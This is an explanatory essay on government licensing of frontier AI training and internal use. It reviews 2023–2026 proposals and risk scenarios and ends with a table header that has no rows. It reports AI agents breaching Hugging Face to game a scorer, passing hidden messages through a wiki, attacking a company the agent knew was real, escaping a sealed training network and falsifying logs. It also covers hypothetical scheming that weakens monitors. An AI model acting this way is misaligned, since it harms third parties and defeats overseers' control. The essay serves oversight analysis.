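# Government approval for AI training runs and for models used only inside the company

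## From training run to public release: the points where a government could step in

Proposals for government approval of frontier AI would require companies to get a public authority's permission before they train a very large AI model, or before they use one inside their own business. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the top of current capability, such as the newest models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Several US laws and bills set the threshold at more than 10^26 training operations (single arithmetic steps). Product regulation usually starts at the point of sale, but AI developers use their strongest models in-house before any customer gets them, partly to build the next model. Governments have to decide whether to intervene during that period and, if so, whether to require permission in advance or rely on a power to halt work already under way.

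### The life of a frontier model

A model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters, that a computer uses to turn an input into an output. Training sets these numbers. In the first phase, pretraining, the developer feeds the model an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make it better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training can take several months, according to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by 24 contributors from universities, think tanks and AI companies. Normally only the staff working on the run see the model at this stage.

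Reinforcement learning follows. The model attempts tasks, such as writing a program that must pass a set of checks. Software scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers use this phase to make a model good at long tasks and to teach it which requests to refuse. It is still training, because it changes what the model can do, and a rule that counted only pretraining would miss it. At this point, only a few more teams in the same company have access to the model.

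During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are complete copies of the model at a given point. Anderljung and colleagues describe them as a way for a company to see how training is going, and suggest that a regulator might require companies to test them for dangerous capabilities partway through. A checkpoint is also a working model that staff can use while the run continues, so a company may have a usable system some time before training ends.

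Outsiders usually get their first look at a model during testing, at the developer's invitation. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 that the company had spent well over six months evaluating GPT-4 between the end of training and release, according to a rush transcript published that day (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). The US government's own testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which examines models under voluntary agreements with developers. By May 2026 CAISI had reported more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased systems, according to the newsletter post *LLMs on Lockdown* (Jordamøn, 2026).

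*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes other cases. Anthropic and OpenAI gave CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, non-public versions of their classifiers (filters that catch harmful requests) so that government testers could try to break them. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found new vulnerabilities. These were serious examinations, but they depended on the company's agreement.

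Internal use means a developer's use of a model for its own work, whether or not the model is ever released to the public. It overlaps with testing and sometimes with training. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it more narrowly, counting only systems available exclusively to the organisation that developed them, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses a similar definition. Charnock and colleagues do not require exclusivity, because a model that customers can buy may also be used for safety-critical work inside the company. A regulator using the narrow definition would stop counting a model as internal on the day of its release, even if the company's engineers kept using it as before.

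Kwon and Casper write that staff at this stage may have "helpful-only" versions of a model, which comply with any request, and models that can access private code and launch training runs. Companies have confirmed some of this. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's disclosure that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", and OpenAI's that its researchers used Codex, its coding system, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. Regulators learn about internal use from what the company reports to them. Kwon and Casper note that internal use doesn't generate the user complaints, press coverage, independent studies and scrutiny from rivals that begin with release.

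Limited outside access may come next. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual release, gated access and hosted access among the options. For example, Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and, as Jordamøn reports, restricted it to selected organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing. Some people outside the company can then form their own view of the model, though the company still chooses who they are.

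Once a model is public, anyone can examine it. If the developer also publishes the weights (another word for the parameters), anyone can copy the model, and a government can't recall the copies. Some models may never be released. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues expected a growing number of the most advanced systems to stay inside the company, possibly for as long as they are in use. They based this forecast on commercial incentives, since a company that automates its own research has a reason to keep the systems that do it to itself.

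### Five tools, from weakest to strongest

At any of these stages, a government could choose among five tools, which differ in how much of the decision they take away from the company. The examples from outside AI all appear in Anderljung and colleagues.

| Tool | How it works | Example outside AI | Where it fits in a model's life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The company publishes information or hands it to an authority | US companies with publicly traded stock file annual and quarterly financial reports | Any stage, usually as a periodic report |
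| Registration | The company files information before it acts, and the authority does not judge the merits | A company registers with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) so that the public can trade its stock | Before a training run, or at first internal use |
| Audit | An independent assessor checks the company against a standard | Outside auditors examine companies' finances | At checkpoints, during testing, and at intervals during internal use |
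| Stop power | The authority may suspend an activity that began without its permission | The SEC can revoke a company's registration, which in effect ends public trading in its stock | At any time once work has begun |
| Approval gate | The law forbids the activity until the authority says yes | A drug company may not sell a new drug until the drug has gone through proper testing | Before training, before internal use, or before release |

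Disclosure, registration and audit leave the company in charge of what it does next, while a stop power and an approval gate both let the authority overrule it. If officials are slow or short of staff, work continues under a stop power but waits under an approval gate. Much of the argument over the two is about which of these outcomes is worse.

A government with the power to stop AI projects also needs weaker powers that let it find out about them, since it can't stop a project it doesn't know exists. Kwon and Casper found this problem in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025. Regulators could request a company's code, data and model weights, but they would already have to know which companies to investigate. They would have no reason to ask about a system used only inside the company.

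Anderljung and colleagues point out that a government can license either the activity or the company. A licence for the company would resemble a bank's: the supervisor examines the applicant, then lets it operate unless it does something that justifies revoking the licence. A licence for the activity could mean a fresh decision for every large run or every new model, which is far more work for both sides. Governments require approval for development less often than for sale, but there are examples. Anyone who wants to test an experimental aircraft in the United States must first get a special certificate and then fly under special restrictions. Kwon and Casper add that drug companies must submit detailed trial protocols to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before testing begins.

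For models used only inside the company, weaker tools such as reporting requirements have advanced furthest. California's SB 53 already requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, to add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's draft federal bill goes further. It would let the Department of Commerce ask a federal judge to block a model's release or use, according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a note by the law firm Baker Botts.

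### Making a model and using it are separate questions

Debates about "licensing AI" often treat two proposals as one. The first would require a company to get government approval before it trains a model. The authority would review the planned size of the run, how well the company protects its systems against theft, and the tests it will carry out during training. The second would require approval before the company uses an existing model for its own work.

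Approval for a training run settles little about whether the firm may use the model internally, and vice versa. If a government required approval only for training, a firm could use a mid-run checkpoint to work on its own code the same week. A firm that needed approval only for internal use could train any model it liked and leave it on its servers, where it might be stolen.

Supporters of requiring approval for training runs argue that a rule that starts at release comes too late, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly in a new model and someone can steal or leak the model once it exists. Opponents reply that the authority would be judging a model that nobody can yet test, using the amount of computation as a rough stand-in for danger. They also expect such a rule to burden useful research, including safety research, and to favour the large companies that can best afford to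 comply.

The case for requiring approval for internal use is that companies give their most capable models their most sensitive jobs, out of outsiders' sight, and that by this stage there is a finished or half-finished model to examine. Kwon and Casper add that internal choices determine which systems the public later gets, and how soon. One objection is that internal use has no clear first day. Staff try a model out, connect it to more tools and keep retraining it, so an approval may not fit the version in use a few days later. Officials would also need access to some of the company's most valuable secrets, and their review could delay ordinary engineering work.

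### What the 2023 licensing proposals covered

The licensing debate usually starts from Altman's Senate testimony in May 2023. In his opening statement he suggested the government consider licensing and testing requirements for the "development and release" of models above a threshold of capabilities. When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses for specific rules, Altman proposed a regulator that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw a licence. He also proposed independent audits and tests that a model must pass before deployment. He told another senator that a threshold based on computation would be easiest to set, but that one based on capabilities, such as the ability to help create novel biological agents, would be more accurate. He intended the scheme for future systems and said the models of 2023 did not need it.

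The wording of Altman's proposal covered development, but its concrete tests all came before deployment "into the world", and he offered no separate rule for what a company does with a model before then. The closest he came was to say that building a very powerful system in secret and then "dropping it on the world all at once" would not go well, which he gave as a reason for releasing models early and in steps.

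The other two witnesses focused on stages after the training run. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI methods, wanted an FDA-style review before any system reached a mass audience, and an agency that could recall products afterwards. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular high-risk uses rather than for the technology itself, and conceded only that some tools might "potentially" need a licence. Senator Lindsey Graham said nobody can simply decide to build a nuclear power plant, and asked why AI should be different.

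Anderljung and colleagues set out the idea more carefully two months later, proposing a licence to deploy a frontier model widely and "potentially" one to develop it. They suggested that conditions for a development licence include security against theft, a register of safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run. One reason they gave for this licence was that companies use models themselves, and try them out on paid testers, before wide release, which blurs the boundary between development and deployment in practice. They also wrote that where a model poses severe risks that the developer cannot reduce with enough confidence, further experiments with it could need a regulator's approval. That would cover some internal work on the most dangerous models, but neither they nor Altman proposed a general requirement for companies to get approval before using their own models.

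They wrote that licensing made sense only for the highest-risk activities and might be excessive for the models of the time. They also warned that governments lacked the technical standards and expert staff that a licensing office would need.

Altman had changed his position by May 2025, when he told senators that the country needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down"; Fortune (2025) called this "worlds away" from what he had said two years before. The idea of requiring government approval returned in early May 2026, after previews of Mythos alarmed officials. According to Mondaq's *How AI Governance Is Being Built In Real Time*, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, compared a possible clearance requirement to FDA review, but the clearance would have applied to release. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026,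 was milder still. According to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), developers may volunteer a model for government testing up to 30 days before wider release, and the order expressly bars reading it as authorising mandatory licensing.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar took the opposite course with a bill that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal body has rules and a process for reviewing models, according to a summary from Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The government would step in while models are being developed, a stage at which Altman and Anderljung's group had only tentatively proposed a check.

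## How a model can create risk without being released

At any given moment, the most capable AI system in the world is probably one that only its developer can use. Stix and colleagues, most of them at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, based their 2025 paper on this premise and a few others. They expected companies to use their best systems for AI research, because researchers are their scarcest staff. The first company to automate that research may gain a lead that rivals can never close, so they expected companies to keep such systems to themselves. Their other premises were that the heads of the leading companies expected AI at about human level within roughly five years, and that nobody had a reliable way to make sure a model pursues the goals its developers intended.

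The forecasts came from people who sell the technology, and the winner-takes-all race is an economic conjecture. The premise about goals is better supported, and the premise about research has since largely come true.

Stix and colleagues derive two scenarios from these premises. In one, people lose control of an AI system that is doing research. In the other, a small group uses a secret system to gain enough power to threaten democratic government. They discuss model theft mostly in footnotes, although it was one of the main reasons people gave in 2023 for licensing training runs. Several things have to go wrong in sequence before any of these three ends in disaster, so it helps to ask which step is least likely.

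### Faster research out of public view

When AI systems take over much of the work of building AI, a company's progress speeds up. Each improved model then helps build the next one sooner. Because this happens inside the company, governments and the people who defend computer networks learn of new abilities late, or only through an accident.

Stix and colleagues quantify the speed-up, starting from an estimate that algorithms become three times more efficient each year, so that after a year a developer needs a third of the computation for the same result. They then suppose that an AI system raises the yearly gain to nine times. A year's worth of progress at the old rate would then take half a year, because 9^(1/2) = 3. They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but because progress is exponential, the rate only doubles. Tripling it would mean a 27-fold gain each year, and the same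 progress would take four months.

The ninefold figure is an assumption, and the step it represents is the weakest in the sequence. AI can do much of a company's research work without making the company's progress much faster. Two companies published relevant figures in September 2026, each based on its own measurements of itself.

Anthropic used internal records such as Slack messages to build an index of how much of its AI research its model Claude performs, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research institute that divided a frontier developer's work into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current systems automate each one. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, the AI does large chunks of work under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads",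 Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none reached AL5.

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days (OpenAI, *Research acceleration*, 2026). By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running 3.1 workdays of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) for every human workday. Jungco (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that this figure measures running time, so it does not mean that each researcher has gained three colleagues.

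OpenAI's account also contains good reasons for caution. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents produced. Researchers ran more experiments each than at any time since January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown, so the increase can't be credited entirely to the agents. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures because the hardest tasks to automate become the bottleneck.

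Suppose the percentages in Anthropic's index were shares of working time, and Claude did its 26% instantly while everything else took as long as before. Because of that bottleneck, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times faster (1 divided by 0.74). The real gain could be larger, since Claude also speeds up work that it doesn't lead, but the index could rise sharply while speed rose only modestly.

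Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its staff became four times as productive on average with Mythos Preview. Figures based on what staff report need care, though. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February and found that a survey of staff on their use of the company's models was little evidence of the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that research could speed up a lot before AI does all of it.

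AI systems have also improved at reproducing the results of published papers. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, they succeeded about 20% of the time on a benchmark of this skill in 2024, and had nearly solved it fifteen months later. But reproducing a paper from its code and data is still far from choosing what to study next.

IFP, a Washington think tank, concludes in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* that rapid progress towards full automation has empirical support, but that the size of the resulting speed-up is much less clear. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns in *When AI Builds AI* that a runaway acceleration may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out. It also finds the existing evidence insufficient for forecasting, and nearly all of that evidence comes from what companies choose to release. Raj reports that Anthropic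 plans to let outside evaluators monitor key measurements. The evidence of progress towards automation is therefore solid, but estimates of the speed-up rest on figures that nobody outside the companies can yet check.

### How far ahead an unreleased model can be

How long a company keeps a model to itself matters because AI models keep improving. Suppose the length of task that the best models can handle doubles every four months. After m months of internal use, the company's newest model would be ahead of its public one by a factor of 2^(m/4), which is about 1.7 after three months and 2.8 after six. If customers had a model that could handle ten-hour tasks, staff would be using one that could handle 17-hour or 28-hour tasks.

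The size of the lead depends heavily on the doubling time. If it were eight months, a six-month gap would give a 1.7-fold lead. If automated research cut it to two months, the same gap would give an eightfold lead. Faster research and secrecy therefore reinforce each other, because a delay of the same length hides a larger jump in ability.

This is a rough guide. It assumes smooth progress, but models arrive in steps, and the company's lead over its public product shrinks on the day of a release. It also compares the internal model only with the company's own public product, when a rival may already be selling something as good. Task length doesn't measure danger either. A model that can work for 28 hours may be no better than its predecessor at designing a pathogen, or it may be the first that can break into a well-defended network unaided.

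There is little public evidence on how long companies have models before releasing them. Stix and colleagues found that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, a system that generates speech, in late 2022, and Stix and colleagues date its public availability to early 2024. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. Meta used TestGen-LLM, which writes software tests, only on its own platforms.

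These cases are few and none is recent. OpenAI used part of the Voice Engine delay for safety research and spent the GPT-4 period on evaluation, so these cases don't show companies hoarding models. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos before it was finished, so a gap counted from the end of training can understate the period of internal use. Charnock and colleagues note that developers have no standard procedure for reporting on such models. A six-month gap is documented, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it is typical.

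### A misaligned model with a hand in its successors

A model is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. This can happen because they mistakenly rewarded the wrong behaviour, or because good behaviour in training does not carry over to real use. Stix and colleagues add that resources would help a system pursue almost any ambitious goal and a shutdown would hinder it, even if the system had no malice or fear.

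In a scenario described by Stix and colleagues, a company uses an unreleased model to improve its AI research. The model cuts the cost of training to a third, and the company gives it more freedom. When ethics reviews and legal checks start to slow it down, the model finds ways around them, and training reinforces this behavior by rewarding each success. The model also hides what it is doing from its developers, which Stix and colleagues call scheming. Eventually it may alter the training of its successors, weaken the software that monitors it, or copy itself to other machines. By the time people notice, the model has spread too widely for them to remove it.

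Parts of this have happened in controlled tests. Models have deliberately introduced subtle mistakes into their work, tried to disable oversight, and tried to copy what they took to be their own weights to another server. Stix and colleagues call some of the scheming seen so far incompetent. Scheming is hard to sustain for weeks and across many systems while people are looking for it.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and private information on how they use and monitor AI. METR concluded that agents plausibly could start a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make it highly robust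 against the companies' defences. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months. In July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, one of several incidents that year.

METR's access was unusually good, but the companies set limits on it. Any of them could have left the exercise without the public finding out, and could redact details. METR also admits that it left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions.

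The danger can also develop more slowly, without any scheming. Anthropic has written, in a passage The Decoder quotes, that rare cases of misalignment could compound as models build their successors, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". Preventing this depends on how well people check each model before it starts work on the next. Stix and colleagues expect companies to check less thoroughly, because they gain by putting each better model to work immediately.

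### Stolen weights

An attacker can steal a model's weights by breaking into the company's network or recruiting someone who already has access. With enough computing power, the attacker can then run the model without the developer's filters, which stay on the company's servers. Stix and colleagues name rival states, terrorist groups and competitors as possible thieves. They also warn that employees could tamper with a training run and plant a hidden flaw that persists from one model to the next.

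Copying is the step a careful company can best prevent, because the weights of a large model are an enormous file and the company can limit how much data leaves its network. Outsiders cannot judge whether any company could hold off a determined intelligence service. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies reach SL4, the fourth of five levels on a published scale for protecting weights, by the time their systems can replace a top AI researcher. By 2025, twenty companies had promised to invest in protecting unreleased weights, but without committing to any such level.

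A thief can take a model that nobody is using, so the risk of theft begins when training produces something worth stealing. Internal use adds to this risk because more staff and machines need access to the model, and agents working on the company's code may be able to read the weights. Theft before release also makes defense harder, because the people who would have to defend against the model have never seen it.

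### A few people with abilities nobody else knows about

Insiders could misuse a model even if it isn't misaligned. Stix and colleagues give the example of an executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access to their company's next system, which outperforms top human experts at hacking, persuasion or military planning. The group begins, perhaps gradually, to use the system for its own ends. Plots ordinarily need many accomplices, any of whom might refuse or talk, but here the system does their work. The group could then build hidden loyalties to itself into systems that the armed forces rely on, or hack automated weapons to take control of them.

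In a less extreme version, nobody plots to gain power. A government comes to depend on one company's AI for its most important work, and the company gains influence as a result. A government that controlled such a system itself could abuse it in the same ways.

The weak step in this scenario is going from having a better system to holding power. Rival companies and governments have their own AI, and being able to complete tasks two or three times as long is far from enough to control a country. Some processes also can't be sped up. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports Anthropic's remark that even a self-improving system could not hold elections sooner than a constitution allows. The scenario becomes plausible only if research has already accelerated so much that one company is far ahead of all others.

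The scenario also requires secrecy. Stix and colleagues argue that rapid progress through better software needs no new data centres, so outsiders would see no sign of it. OpenAI's account weakens this argument a little, since the company expects computing power to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks fade. Staff can also raise the alarm. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". But most employees in this scenario don't know what is happening, so they can't warn anyone about it.

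### Whether internal use is safer than release

Keeping a model inside the company reduces the risk of misuse by strangers, such as a terrorist who wants help with a weapon. A public model has a vast number of users, some of them hostile, while an internal model is used by employees whom the company has chosen and can identify and dismiss. The company can also log everything they do and switch the model off. The reduction in risk is greatest when the alternative is publishing the weights.

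It works less well against the other dangers, partly because the model no longer has only a few users, and most of the users whose conduct matters here are copies of the model. Raj reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026.

Monitoring has improved. In 2025 Stix and colleagues cited a report that AI companies did not appear to monitor internal use at all. Anthropic now says that an automated monitor checks every action by those 30,000 agents before it takes effect. In August the monitor checked more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000. A separate system reviews activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks, and about 50 of those reach a person.

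That may be a sensible way to use human attention. It also makes the arrangement's safety depend on automated monitors, and none of these figures include what those monitors miss. METR found holes in part of Anthropic's monitoring when it ran a test attack.

Stix and colleagues point out that safeguards often make a model less capable, which gives a company a reason to relax them for its own staff, and that failures customers never see do less damage to the company's reputation. An internal agent that goes wrong may be able to change the code that trains the next model, whereas a member of the public who tricks a chatbot usually gets a harmful answer.

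Limiting the number of people who can use a secret system increases the risk that a small group will abuse it, because fewer people are in a position to notice.

### What Stix and colleagues recommend

Stix and colleagues address their proposals to companies. Most large developers already have a safety policy that calls for tests before release and for extra precautions if the results exceed a set threshold. The proposals would extend these policies to internal use, with tests for scheming before staff get access. Each company would write rules on which employees and AI agents may use a system and for what, and would narrow access as systems become more capable. One internal team would run the tests, and a board would then decide whether the company may use the model. Stix and colleagues prefer a board of outside experts because employees have a conflict of interest.

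The company would share its test results and usage rules with selected government agencies. The public would get only an outline, to avoid encouraging a race between companies. The company and the government would also prepare emergency plans together. In return, the government might offer help with security or energy supplies.

Tests for hidden goals are the weak point, because a model that is good at hiding its goals might pass them. Stix and colleagues recognise this and expect that companies will also have to check whether their defences would hold against such a model.

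Their recommendations also conflict with each other. Narrow access protects against theft and careless use, but it leaves fewer people who know what the system can do, which makes it easier for a small group to abuse it. Sharing information with the government is meant to offset that risk. For the most capable systems, they also suggest that the board could consist of government officials, or that an agency could have the power to veto certain decisions. They leave regulation outside the scope of the paper, but a board of officials with the final say over internal use would amount to a government approval requirement.

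## What went wrong before release in 2026

After a review covering February and March 2026, METR judged that AI agents could plausibly start running without their developer's knowledge. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers, and OpenAI realised the agents were its own only after the victim had gone public. Anthropic then searched its test records and found that its models had broken into three organisations. In September, an agent in an OpenAI training run reached the internet from an environment that OpenAI believed was sealed. All the copies involved were in testing or training, not serving customers.

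### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 21 July, OpenAI said its models were behind the attack.

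The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop customers from doing this, to measure the most the models could do. It intended the agents to work alone and offline, but some got past both restrictions, according to its technical report of 26 August. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service, took full control of at least one underlying machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

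Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI reviewing the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that had found a shared place to leave messages. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can buy, but without the customer version's filters.

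OpenAI says the agents were trying to steal the answers, while Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Either way, the trouble started with tasks that had no proper solution. OpenAI's tests included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents' written reasoning shows that they joined the attack even though they recognised it as out of bounds and unethical.

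OpenAI calls the attack "an outlier scenario" caused by impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. One of the three investigators, writing personally in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last. The impossible tasks, at least, were not rare. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks can't be solved in the intended way, and OpenAI admits that it is hard to ensure every task has a proper solution in training runs of this size.

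### The warnings OpenAI had

In May and June, OpenAI began reinforcement learning on several research models that it did not plan to release, and one of them later drove the attack, according to OpenAI's summary. On 12 May, an agent in training left other agents a note asking for a missing file. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet without permission, and around that time an internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access. Also on 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack, agents in an unrelated piece of research used Hugging Face users' credentials to create a repository on the site.

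A security tool raised an alarm on 27 June. On-call staff traced the activity to the ExploitGym test, saw that agents were passing messages, and decided the run could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity took down an internal service, and the next day responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI made repairs and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

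OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board in early July, although their own on-call staff had seen it a week earlier. Axios reported more bluntly in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company "missed and failed to act on" several signs. OpenAI writes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its blog summary that they "should have".

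Training had also made the behaviour worse. OpenAI later reviewed the records and found that agents had been rewarded for getting around the limits of their environment, and that they did so more often as one training run went on. Unauthorised data sharing between agents also rose sharply during training. Anyone who tested checkpoints for these behaviours, or read the agents' reasoning during the run, had a fair chance of noticing them.

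OpenAI alerted Hugging Face on 20 July, the day it found the link, and told the public a day later. That was quick measured from 20 July, but staff had first noticed agents on the internet eight weeks earlier.

### Posts on a German wiki

OpenAI was slower to disclose another episode from the same spring. Agents on timed web-retrieval tasks found they could write to DSEwiki, a disused German site for software developers, although OpenAI meant them only to read the web. They used it as a message board and kept posting after the administrator began deleting their pages, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026).

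Outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts and published their findings on 4 September. The next day, OpenAI admitted that it had not told the public and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). It had kept quiet for weeks, according to Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026). Within days, Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) reported that the agents had used more than ten further sites, but that their behaviour did not amount to hacking.

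The harm was small, but the episode shows how much the public record depends on what a company chooses to publish. Without the Nightingale researchers, the public would have had no account of it in September, and perhaps none at all.

### Three break-ins by Anthropic's models

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had identified three incidents by 24 July. It told the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. That was about a week after the search began and around three months after the first break-in, in April. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach by then had noticed anything.

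Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests that an outside firm, Irregular, helped run. The model had to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular about the set-up, the model's instructions wrongly said it had no internet access.

- Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company that shared its name with the fictional one, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised in all four runs that the system was real and did not stop.
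- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Early on, its reasoning noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, but it then concluded that it was in a simulation.
- An unnamed research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the target was real.

Those six runs came out of 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is reasonable for the environment that was mistakenly left unsealed, but harder to accept for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking a company it had recognised as real. Anthropic also sees a hopeful pattern in the newest model's decision to stop, but acknowledges that three uncontrolled cases aren't enough to establish a pattern.

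OpenAI has disclosed incidents in which its models reached the public internet during third-party evaluations. One of the evaluators, the UK government's AI Security Institute, had deliberately allowed internet access to make its test realistic. A public authority that tests models before approving them would take on the same risk.

### The training run of 20 September

By September OpenAI had tightened its research network and expanded its monitoring. On 20 September an agent built on an internal research model was doing a search exercise in training, using an offline copy of the web that OpenAI had given it. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent 18 questions to a public chatbot, most of them containing clues from the task, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

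Monitoring flagged the breach in 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff were unsure whether to stop it, and did so by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. The public knew within a week. By then, OpenAI had paused other work with its most capable models.

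No outside organisation seems to have suffered any damage. The incident still matters because OpenAI's safety case for the run was wrong. It assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model escaped even though, as OpenAI notes, its training already penalised this behaviour.

### How far the accounts can be trusted

Nearly everything known about these cases comes from the companies involved. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI and saw more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but OpenAI defined the period they could study and could redact anything it had not made public. OpenAI removed some context about how the research model was trained and used. Their review did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how good its own investigation was. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication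 and did not check its claims.

Most of the transcripts are missing a small part of what the agent did, and agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them, apparently to see whether they could. The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse it. They wrote that they could not rule out that it had misled them. METR wants deeper investigations that trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, and accepts that these could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

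Both companies stress that most of the tests ran without the safeguards that customers get. OpenAI found that its standard ChatGPT set-up can cut agents' tendency to attack infrastructure in such a test more than a hundredfold, and Anthropic says its product safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. If so, these incidents are weak evidence about the danger to chatbot users but stronger evidence about research environments, where companies often run models without those safeguards.

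Counting incidents also penalises the companies that look for them. Anthropic has three break-ins on its record because it searched 141,006 runs, while a company that never searched would have none on record. Some details may stay private for good reasons. Sam Altman said the affected companies will decide whether to disclose vulnerabilities that OpenAI's agents have found in their systems, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*.

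### Which rule would have reached which case

Nobody can rerun July under a different law, so the answers below are judgements, and the "no" answers are safer than the "yes" answers.

| Case | Did a release-only rule apply? | Would an application filed before training have foreseen it? | Would approval of internal use have covered it? | Would monitoring or incident reporting have caught it sooner? |
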